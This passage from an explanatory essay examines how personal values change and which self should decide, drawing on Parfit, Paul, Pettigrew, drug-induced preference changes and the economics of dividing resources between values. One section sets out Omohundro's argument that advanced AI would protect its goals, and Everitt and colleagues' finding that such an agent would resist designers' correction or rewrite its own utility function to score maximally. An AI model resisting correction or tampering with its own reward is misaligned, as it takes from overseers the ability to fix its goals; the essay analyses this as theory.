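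On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. We would expect this even if their values had stayed the same, because someone who is almost indifferent between two patients can easily choose either. To look for deeper changes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models. The models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

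Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. An AI trained on their choices should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which it was, so their data contain a small-scale version of the problem of legitimate change.

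### A weekend of deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls to find out what a random sample of the public would think after balanced briefings, small-group discussions and questions to experts. One such poll in 2019 brought together more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend, and supporters of the two main parties left less divided over policy than when they arrived.

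This is encouraging evidence about policy, but weaker evidence about values. Like the university applicant, a voter who changes her mind about an immigration programme after learning what it costs may still care about the same things as before. The organisers also chose the briefings and set the rules of discussion. Different rules might have led people to a different agreement, or to none.

### Countries moving apart

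National values have moved apart over several decades, without anyone organising the process. The World Values Survey included the same 40 questions in each of its seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. Across the 76 countries that took part more than once, with 406,185 respondents in all, countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent on euthanasia.

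Much of the change comes from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant of individual choices faster than the rest of the world. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have grown more alike, and the overall divergence has slowed.

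These figures are evidence against the idea that trade, travel and shared media will bring everyone's values together. They are weaker evidence about how reflection changes values, because values also respond to politics, religion and national pride. A widening gap also doesn't always mean that values will end up different. Between 2000 and about 2020, approval of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew, but approval rose in both places, and Hong Kong could be moving toward the same level more slowly. Australia and Pakistan are harder to explain this way because they moved in opposite directions on obedience.

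### The experiment nobody has run

Theories of true values concern what people would value if they had far more time, information and ability than anyone has ever had. No simulation or survey tests this. The simulated people have only seven sentences or a few features to think about, and the real participants had minutes, a weekend or a fortnight. The surveys span forty years, but they compare different people living ordinary lives.

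Extrapolating from any of this would be risky, in either direction. Under the rule 3w² − 2w³, two people who start at 0.10 and 0.15 move to about 0.03 and 0.06. The gap between them shrinks, so a researcher who studied only people like them would see convergence and might expect it everywhere, even though people who start above 0.5 move to the other extreme. Someone who saw the moderates drift apart could not conclude that they would keep doing so once they were wiser, because becoming wiser might change the rule. Better memory, for example, could stop the order in which people meet arguments from influencing them, or it could make a first impression harder to forget.

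## Which self decides when values will change

Someone who foresees that her values will change can try to prevent herself from acting on the later ones. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

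By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from the promise.

In the first version of the story, the young man asks his wife to regard the man he may become as only his "later self". Parfit (1984) changed this to "corrupted later self" when he retold the story in *Reasons and Persons*. "Corrupted" is the young man's judgment, and the older man would probably say that he had grown up.

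### The promise to the younger man

Most of us think that someone who has received a promise can always waive it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one is in a different position, because addiction clouds his judgement. Nothing clouds the husband's judgement, so his wife can think that he is unable to release her only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. She would then be like someone who promised a dying friend to help his children.

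Parfit thinks that what matters in a person's survival is the psychological links between different times, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. When these links are weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. People could abuse this way of speaking, for instance by blaming this morning's bank robbery on a past self, but nobody would have to believe them. The wife's case is different because she sincerely believes that the young man she married has gone.

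This reasoning also weakens the young man's right to sign the document. If the middle-aged husband is nearly another person, the young man was giving away another person's land. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves, and argues that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. His example is a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares about the man who will fall ill fifty years later.

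Contract law raises the same difficulty. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Aditi Bagchi argues that because people keep revising their values, binding commitments favour their older values over their newer ones. She regards this fickleness as a valuable moral feature of people, although it conflicts with other things that matter.

Suppose the ideals are reversed. A young reactionary makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, in case he becomes a socialist. He becomes one and asks her to release him. Many people who wanted the first wife to keep her promise will want this one to break it, which suggests that they were thinking about the peasants as much as about loyalty to earlier selves. The first wife may be right to refuse, but her best reason is that the peasants need the land, and that reason holds whether she listens to her husband's earlier or later self.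 If only the couple's own comfort were at stake, it would be harder to justify overruling the later self, who has to live with the result.

### What it is like to be someone else

The Russian knew which change he feared, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we often face changes we can't picture at all. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) begins with an offer to become a vampire. You can only know what being a vampire is like after becoming one, so it is unclear how you could compare that life with your present one (Paul 2019).

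According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul uses the term for experiences that both teach a person what something is like, when she could not have learned it otherwise, and change her core preferences or the way she lives. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably does only the first. Paul's main real-life example of an experience that does both is becoming a parent.

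To calculate as the university applicant did, a prospective parent must assign a value to life with a child. Paul holds that this value depends largely on what that life would be like for the parent, which she can't know yet, so she can't do the calculation. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty, where someone knows how good each outcome would be but not which will happen. Even if she could assign the value, she would still face the problem that parenthood may change what she values.

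Critics have mostly attacked Paul's claim that we cannot assign a value to a transformative experience before we have it. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that parenthood might then not be transformative for that person, because caring for the sibling had already changed them. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that one can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In their example, nobody can describe what is in a box, but everyone who looks inside has a good time, so it is sensible to look.

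Testimony about parenthood is less uniform than that, and Sarah Moss points out that it is hard to apply to oneself. Suppose that half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Prospective parents may differ in unidentified ways that matter just as much.

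Sometimes the unknown value doesn't affect the answer. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) proposed scoring the options on several criteria. Suppose a woman gives 40 per cent of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what parenthood would feel like. Her partner wants a child, and the options are equal on money, so each gets half of that weight. Having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 before the experience is counted. Remaining childless could score at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, even if the experience counted entirely in its favour. Reuter and Messerli found that people often give the experience little enough weight for the other criteria to settle the choice. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may neglect the experience simply because it is hard to evaluate.

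Paul argues more broadly that such a personal choice should be authentic, so people must value the outcome for themselves instead of relying on other people's ratings. She suggests they choose based on whether they want to *discover* the new life and who they would become in it. But a child deserves parents who are motivated by more than curiosity, and a wish for discovery doesn't help someone choose between two options that would both transform them.

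Even if she knew exactly how parenthood would feel, she would still not know whether to consult her present, career-driven self or, as Bykvist puts it, the family-oriented person she expects to become.

### Learning to care

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work over a long period to acquire a value. Someone who hopes to become a wine connoisseur doesn't yet know what there is to appreciate in a glass of wine, so she can't have a connoisseur's reasons for tasting it. Callard thinks she acts on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons to pursue a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". These reasons are incomplete, but they make it rational to start. The choice is also her own, because she is deliberately trying to become someone who cares about wine.

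This fits Daniel's route to jazz but not Finley's. Callard's account also fills a gap in Paul's by explaining why someone would prefer one discovery to another: an aspirant wants a particular good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard thinks even parenthood is less of a leap than Paul supposes, because many people think and learn about it for a long time before they decide.

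However, people can foresee many changes in their values without aspiring to them. An emigrant may move for the salary, knowing that she will probably absorb her neighbours' values but not hoping to. The young Russian dreads his change. An aspirant may also be wrong that there is anything to grasp. A recruit might attend a cult's meetings because the members seem to see something she doesn't, and her reasons could feel to her exactly as Daniel's felt to him. By the time she grasps the value well enough to judge it, she may already be a believer. Aspiration is good evidence that a person helped bring about her own change, but much weaker evidence that the new value was worth acquiring.

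### Following present or future values

Pettigrew describes someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child. She has close friends and spends much of her free time helping run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults. She prefers this life to being a parent, but she expects that if she adopted, she would love the child and come to prefer parenthood.

Some invented numbers, all assumed for now to be on the same scale, illustrate the conflict. She now rates adopting at 4 and not adopting at 8. Her later self will rate her life at 10 if she adopts and still at 8 if she doesn't.

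If she follows her present values, she won't adopt, because 8 is more than 4. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends this rule by arguing that a rational agent should maximize expected utility according to her current beliefs and values. The rule can still take her later self into account. If she cares now about that self's happiness, her concern has already helped determine the 4, and adding her later self's rating might count it twice.

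The rule looks wise in cases of temptation. Suppose a man wants to spend five minutes on social media and would rather spend none than thirty. He knows that once he logs on he will want the thirty, so he installs an app that will cut him off after five. We tend to approve, partly because he would regret the half-hour as soon as he logged off. The adoptive parent's new values, by contrast, will probably last, so no later self would be glad that the earlier one had refused.

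Applied to lasting changes, the rule hinders growth. Each year, the woman could decline to adopt because of the values she has then, and never become the parent who would have been glad she adopted. The rule also lets people treat their future selves badly. A man who despises idleness could refuse to save for retirement so that his older self, who will want to go fishing, has to keep working.

If she follows her future values instead, she will adopt, because 10 is more than 8. But this rule favours any change that leads the person to approve of it afterwards. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone who is strongly opposed to adopting into doing it. A few months later the government reveals what it did, and the parent, who now adores the child, is delighted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler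 proposed that a nudge, an influence that leaves people's options open, should be acceptable if it makes them better off "as judged by themselves". The government's campaign passes this test if we use the parent's later judgement.

### Weighing the selves together

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves who take turns making decisions for the group. As he explains in his Open for Debate post, the present self owes future selves some weight because her decision will affect them. She may also owe past selves some weight if their sacrifices put her where she is. Each option's value is the weighted average of the ratings these selves give it.

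Leaving out the past for a moment, let *a* be the weight on the present self, from 0 to 1, and 1 − *a* the weight on the later self. Then:

Adopting = 4*a* + 10(1 − *a*) = 10 − 6*a*

Not adopting = 8*a* + 8(1 − *a*) = 8

Adopting wins when 10 − 6*a* is more than 8, so when *a* is below one third.

| Weight on the present self | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 8 |
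| 1/3 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 8 |

The top row is the rule of following future values, and the bottom row is the rule of following present ones.

The formula can also account for uncertainty about how she will change. Suppose she gives her present self a weight of 0.2, and her later self will rate parenthood at only 2 if she doesn't take to it. She should then adopt only if she is more than 87.5 per cent confident that she will take to it.

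Past selves can change the result too. Suppose she dreamed of adopting when she was younger, and her younger self rated adopting at 10 and not adopting at 5. If she weights her present and later selves equally and ignores her younger self, adopting loses by 7 to 8. If she gives her younger self a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each, adopting wins by 7.6 to 7.4. Counting her younger self has some appeal if that self went without holidays to save for the adoption, but less if she only daydreamed about it.

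This arithmetic works only if both selves' scores are on a common scale. The later self might say 10 only because parents use enthusiastic language. If her 10 corresponds to 8.5 on the scale she uses now, adopting scores higher only when *a* is below one ninth. Pettigrew has suggested ways of lining up the scales, and one could start from things she values equally before and after the change, such as freedom from toothache. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul doubts meaningful comparisons are possible. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as other people, when part of the problem is how to see them as oneself.

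We also need a way to set the weights. Parfit argued that it can be rational to care less about one's future self when the psychological connections to that self are weaker, and in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew uses the strength of these connections to help set the weights. This favours staying the same, because the more a choice would change someone, the less weight the resulting self gets. If adopting would change the woman so much that her later self deserves only half the weight, she shouldn't adopt.

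It also fails to settle the conflict between the Russian's younger and older selves. Suppose that at twenty-five and at fifty he gives 0.7 of the weight to his current self and 0.3 to the other, and that each self rates its favoured use of the land at 10 and the alternative at 0. At twenty-five, giving the land away scores 7 and keeping it scores 3. At fifty, the scores are reversed. His wife still has to choose which self's weighting to follow. Fixing one set of weights for his whole life would remove the reversal, but the weights could not then depend on how closely each self is connected to the present one.

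A more serious problem arises when someone else has designed the later self. Before the cult, Elsa might rate joining at 0 and staying out at 6, and a later Elsa who stayed out would agree about the 6. If the converted Elsa rates her new life at 100, joining wins unless the present Elsa has at least 94 per cent of the weight. Capping the scale at 10 lowers that threshold to 40 per cent, but the adoption won only if the present self had less than a third of the weight. So on these numbers, under the weighted rule, joining the cult wins across a wider range of weights than the adoption does. Pettigrew could reply that a self produced by manipulation deserves little or no weight. That seems right, but he would then need a way to recognize manipulation that doesn't depend on how much any of the selves likes the outcome.

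## Changing one's own values step by step

The young Russian who signed away his estates was protecting his values against a change he foresaw. A well-known argument from AI research implies that any rational agent would try to do the same. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, in print 2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it.

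The derivation is short. Suppose an agent has utility function U and could replace it with V. If it keeps U, its later self will bring about whichever available outcome scores highest on U. Call that outcome *a*. If it switches, its later self will bring about the outcome that scores highest on V, which we can call *b*. The agent has not switched yet, so it compares the two futures using U. Since *a* is the best available outcome by that measure,

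U(*a*) ≥ U(*b*)

Keeping U is therefore at least as good as switching, and strictly better unless *b* scores just as well on U. *b*'s high score on V does not affect the decision.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript, describes an agent that loves books and meets a malicious arsonist, who suggests that it should want to burn them. If it took the suggestion, its later self would be delighted with the bonfire, but its present self sees only a future with fewer books. Similarly, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a paperclip-making machine that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine needs a criterion to decide which goal is better, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips.

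Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. An agent might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might add a desire for revenge and let its enemies know, to make them less likely to attack. Threats and bribes can also give an agent reason to change its values. If someone powerful enough orders the paperclip machine to change its goal, obeying may lead to more paperclips than refusing. In all these cases the agent still judges the change by the values it has before making it.

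The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. On its account, an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. This seems right about an agent whose goals drift. It is less convincing about an agent that deliberates over a switch, because that agent still has the old goal and can see that switching would be bad for that goal.

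### What the agent has to foresee

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses an action and its next utility function at each step. They found that the agent will make only harmless changes to itself if it foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the future by its current utility function.

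One of their examples is a program that is rewarded for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It could then give itself the maximum score of 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it now wins 60 per cent of its games and would win 5 per cent if it stopped trying to win and moved at random.

| Kind of agent | Value per game if it keeps its goal | Value per game if it rewrites its goal | What it does |
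|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges the future by its future utility function | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant: uses its current function but does not foresee that it will play differently | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic: uses its current function and foresees that it will play differently | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent sides with its future values, following the same rule that led the woman in the adoption case to adopt. Under this rule, an agent that can freely choose its values should choose the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

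An agent that protects its values may be protecting bad ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. And if its utility function was supposed to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it would prefer to stop learning. Both are forms of lock-in that the agent reaches by reasoning correctly from its current values.

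The result also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best. Let ε be the largest shortfall such an agent tolerates, and let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which it discounts the future at each step. A loss that begins at step *t* then counts for only γ^(t−1) times its size at step 1, so the agent may accept a change to itself that will eventually cost as much as

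ε / γ^(t−1)

If each step is worth at most 1, the agent can lose at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.07 at the twentieth, 1.75 at the fiftieth and the full 10 by the sixty-seventh. Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents may do much better than this worst case. They also found that mistakes of knowledge do not grow in this way. An agent that is slightly wrong about the world, but chooses perfectly given what it believes, has no reason to make changes that look harmful to it.

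### Why people only partly fit

The derivation assumes an agent that judges everything by a single utility function, but people have conflicting values. Someone who cares about both adventure and family may find that a change in herself is good by one value and bad by the other. Unlike Clippy, she also has no separate store of values to guard, so habits, moods and friendships can change her values without her deciding anything.

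People also often want to change their values. A short-tempered father may wish he cared less about winning arguments and more about his children's feelings. One could reply that his utility function already gives weight to kindness, and that he is only bringing his other desires into line with it. That would preserve the argument but make it much less informative. The claim would then be that he will protect whichever of his values we count as his utility function, and deciding which ones to count is the difficult part.

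People also don't reliably meet the two conditions that Everitt and colleagues found. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 adults. Some reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than those ten years older said they had changed. The older group may have exaggerated, but most of us seem to resemble the ignorant agent. And someone who takes a step because "you'll be glad you did" is reasoning like the hedonistic agent.

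### Gandhi and the murder pills

Someone who foresees each change and judges it by his current values can still go badly wrong if he considers only one step at a time. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, as the value-preservation argument predicts, because he doesn't want people to die.

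Now someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. This is a good deal by his own values, so he takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

Suppose each pill removes one percentage point of Gandhi's reluctance to murder and earns him a million dollars. The original Gandhi would go down to 95 per cent, for five million dollars, and no further. But 95-per-cent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and doesn't mind becoming 90-per-cent Gandhi. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a self up to five points below him, each will take five more pills. After a hundred pills, he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder.

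Each Gandhi in this story approves of his choice when he makes it. The first accepts the second and the second accepts the third, but the first would be horrified by the third. This is a serious weakness in the idea that reflection is trustworthy as long as the person approves each small step.

A Gandhi who foresaw this might refuse even the first pill, because if he has no way to stop later, he is choosing between no pills and a hundred. But then he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anybody would notice. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance to stopping at five. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out,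 even when it has no other advantage.

The friend's threat works only if 95-per-cent Gandhi still cares more about his possessions than about the next few million dollars, and the oath works only if he still respects oaths. So the commitment has to depend on something the pills don't change, which is easy to find when they affect just one trait. But if a cult changed most of what Elsa cared about, there might be nothing left to threaten her with.

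Alexander describes the same pattern, without any pills, in an evening of computer gaming. He means to stop at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at ten past they do again. If he has settled on midnight beforehand, he can see the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing until dawn.

A fence, like the Russian's document, protects whatever values its builder has, good or bad. Gandhi at 95 per cent would want his own fence at 90. If each pill instead made a violent man 1 per cent gentler, we would hope that he had no friend to hold his possessions as a guarantee that he would stop.

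### When each step looks like moral progress

Gandhi at least knows that the pills make him worse by his own lights, and takes them for the money. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, tells a story in which nobody has to bribe him. His target is Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. He imagines how his own values might develop if each version of him could create the next:

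1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to rank humans above animals, so he extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, and extends it to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
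6. Armstrong 6 reflects that there may be beauty in anything, and values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He concludes that he should destroy all life and keep what remains in stasis.

Armstrong does not think the last version's values are justified merely because they developed from his own, since he says he could probably come to accept any values under torture. Now that he knows where the process would lead, he would change it. He claims only that such drift is possible, not that it is inevitable, and he wants his initial values to prevail when the conflict is large.

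In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky imagines showing the story to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation should not work. The AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it, which are hard questions to answer. Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, imagines an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to grant rights to black people because the same reasoning would soon give rights to women. The man correctly predicts where the argument leads, but he is wrong to reject it for that reason. Gloor agrees that the seven steps are ridiculous, but he thinks we should judge them by the reasoning at each step, not by how shocking the conclusion is.

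On that approach, Armstrong 4 looks like the first to go clearly wrong. The lack of a sharp boundary around sentience doesn't show that sentience doesn't matter, just as the lack of a sharp boundary around baldness doesn't show that everyone is bald. The next version makes the same mistake about life. Armstrong 3 asks a fair question about why species should matter, even if giving every sentient creature equal weight is a poor answer.

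This deals with the story as told, but Armstrong invites readers who dislike the details to substitute a drift of their own. A better-built series might contain no mistake that its first member could detect. A third commenter suggests that the AI should refuse any first step whose eventual consequences the person would now find objectionable. He admits that this gives a racist the same veto as anyone else, and as a compromise he proposes allowing only two or three steps at a time. That would slow the drift, but, as with Gandhi, someone who had already taken three steps would decide about the fourth.

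### Drugs that change what patients want

Real pills can change what people want. Dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, are one example. They treat Parkinson's disease, which kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and motivation. The drugs imitate dopamine and help patients to move, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

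In a study published in 2010, the neurologist Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these four problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Across the whole group, 5.0 per cent gambled compulsively and 5.7 per cent bought compulsively. A survey at a single point in time can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but case reports also suggest that they were. In 2005 doctors at the Mayo Clinic described eleven patients who had become pathological gamblers while taking an agonist. Seven developed the problem within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose, and the other four stopped gambling after they came off it.

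Patients who have stopped taking a drug may disown what they did while on it. Didier Jambart, a French father of two, began taking ropinirole in 2003 and gambled away his family's savings. His behaviour returned to normal when he came off the drug in 2005. He sued the manufacturer, and in 2012 an appeal court in Rennes awarded him nearly €200,000. He spoke of the gambling as a disaster that had happened to him and his family, and had no wish to defend it as something he had valued at the time.

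Some of these patients are like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. They hate the gambling while they are doing it, so their behaviour has changed more than their values have. Others see nothing wrong with it until they stop taking the drug, and while they are on it they come closer to a real value change.

The fact that a drug caused such a change is not enough to make it corruption. Antidepressants affect more than mood. In a trial that the psychologist Tony Tang and colleagues published in 2009, patients on the antidepressant paroxetine became considerably more outgoing and less anxious by temperament than patients on a placebo whose depression had improved by the same amount. Someone who becomes more outgoing may well come to care more about company and less about solitude, but most people would not call her corrupted.

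The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient of this kind in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). Tess, as he calls her, had spent years looking after other people and pursuing unhappy affairs with married men. On Prozac she became confident and sociable, and lost interest in such affairs. Some months after coming off the drug, she told Kramer she was not herself, and she went back on it.

Tess and Jambart both gave their verdicts while off the drug, so their testimony is better evidence than the converted Elsa's gratitude to the cult, which still influences her. Their testimony isn't conclusive, because a person off the drug also judges from a particular standpoint. Tess may have been starting to feel low again, and Jambart had lost his savings.

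Tess and the Parkinson's patients also agreed to different things. Tess took a drug to change how she felt, although neither she nor Kramer expected it to change so much, whereas Parkinson's patients take theirs to help them move. Doctors can now warn these patients about gambling, but someone who accepts a 5 per cent risk of becoming a gambler has not chosen to become one, just as a driver has not chosen to crash.

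The effect on the rest of the person's life also matters. Compulsive gambling uses up the money, time and trust that a person needs for nearly everything else he cares about. Recovery from depression usually has the opposite effect, since depression makes it hard to care about anything. Tess's case doesn't fit the idea that an antidepressant restores a patient's real values, however. She had been unhappy since childhood, so the self she missed was one she had first experienced on Prozac.

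The gambling counts as corruption because patients did not seek it, they reject it when the drug wears off, and it wrecks most of what they cared about before and after taking the drug. Some patients report that their antidepressant leaves them emotionally flat and less concerned about people they love. If they would hate this once off the drug, the change isn't legitimate just because a doctor prescribed the drug for depression.

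Doctors can sometimes choose what state a patient is in when they ask what he wants. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease and electrodes in his brain. With the current on, he could move well but was manic, and medication did not control the mania. With the current off, he was calm and clear-headed but so disabled that he needed a nursing home. His doctors switched the current off, judged him competent and asked which he preferred. He chose to have it on, and they committed him to a psychiatric ward, as he had asked.

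## When one value crowds out the others

Compulsive gambling can crowd out most of what a Parkinson's patient cared about. People can also end up with fewer values by thinking carefully about them, and they are usually pleased with the result. A woman who cares about honesty, beauty, loyalty and other people's happiness might try to make her values consistent and conclude that only happiness matters. Or she might keep all four values but care slightly more about happiness, and find that once she pursues them efficiently enough, she puts everything she has into happiness.

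### Making values consistent

Giovanni's judgment about the drowning child conflicts with his judgment about the distant child, so he has to drop something if he wants to be consistent. If he drops the weaker side of every such conflict, he may end up with very few values.

*Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes a similar process in which an agent learns to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The agent balances simplicity against conservatism, which here means keeping the values it already has. Someone with separate worries about rivers, forests and whales might come to think of herself as an environmentalist and lose little by it. Utilitarians go much further. They start with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Ngo says this requires them to accept many unattractive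 conclusions, so it mostly appeals to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism.

Simplifying most of one's values also creates pressure to drop the rest. Ngo raises this possibility for AI systems in training, but it could also happen to a person. Suppose a woman has a dozen values and decides that eleven of them are ways of promoting welfare. The twelfth, keeping promises to the dead, doesn't fit. Dropping it would once have removed one value out of twelve, but now it would make her moral theory twice as simple. She may drop it without having found any argument against it.

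When two beliefs about the world contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so there is good reason to remove the conflict. Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives the example of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story will probably contradict something the detective knows, because all the facts of the case have to fit together. Queloz quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that evaluative beliefs are different because they "are not part of the attempt to describe a single world". If honesty and kindness recommend different things to say about a friend's singing, for example, both may still be worth caring about.

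Consistency doesn't require a person to have only one value. It rules out some combinations of choices, such as Francene's holiday preferences, which ran in a circle, but someone with several values can avoid that. She can put honesty first when a patient asks for a diagnosis and kindness first when a friend asks about his singing, and still rank all her options in a consistent order.

### Dividing a hundred units

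Even a perfectly consistent person can spend everything on one value. Suppose a woman has 100 units of time and money to divide between music and friendship. She gives music a weight of 0.51 and friendship a weight of 0.49. Let x be the amount she spends on music.

If every unit is worth as much as the last, the total value is

0.51x + 0.49(100 − x) = 49 + 0.02x

Each unit she moves to music adds 0.02, so she should spend all 100 on music. Her total is then 51, compared with 50 for an even split, so she has given up friendship entirely for a gain of 2 per cent.

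Suppose instead that value is logarithmic, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. She now wants to maximize

0.51 ln(x) + 0.49 ln(100 − x)

At the best split, the last unit spent on each good adds the same value. If she spends x units on music, then 0.51/x = 0.49/(100 − x), so she spends 51 units on music and 49 on friendship.

In between, the value of an amount x might be proportional to x^p, for some p between 0 and 1. The best ratio of music to friendship is then (0.51/0.49)^(1/(1 − p)).

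| How value grows with the amount | Music | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 51 | 49 |
| x^0.5 | 52 | 48 |
| x^0.9 | 60 | 40 |
| x^0.99 | 98 | 2 |
| Linearly | 100 | 0 |

A tiny difference in weight crowds out friendship only if value is very nearly linear. A larger difference can do so even when value is further from linear. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, friendship gets only about 0.02 units under x^0.9. The weights never change here, unlike in the earlier model of reflection that drove a weight to 0 or 1.

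A value can lose nearly all of its share of a person's resources even though she devotes as much to it as before. This can happen when one value has diminishing returns and another does not. Most everyday goods have diminishing returns, since the fifth concert of the week is rarely as good as the first. But someone who saves lives may reasonably think that the thousandth life matters as much as the first. Suppose she also values friendship, with diminishing returns, so that spending f units of resources on it is worth 0.9 ln(f) to her, while each unit spent on saving lives is worth 0.01. Her best plan is to spend 90 units on friendship whenever she has at least that many. That is 90 per cent of her resources if she has 100 units, but less than 1 per cent if she has 10,000.

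### Why agreement in ordinary life is misleading

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains why people may not notice such differences until they reach extremes. Grip strength and arm strength usually go together, so it makes sense to call people strong or weak. Yet the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander thinks happiness is similar. People agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, but which countries rank as happiest depends on what researchers ask. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries rank highest for positive emotions, and African countries rank highest for how meaningful people find their lives.

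Children presumably learn what "happy" means from clear cases like these, which fit several definitions equally well. One child might use the word mainly for satisfaction with life and another mainly for positive emotion. They would agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and could go years without noticing that they mean different things, until somebody asked them to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

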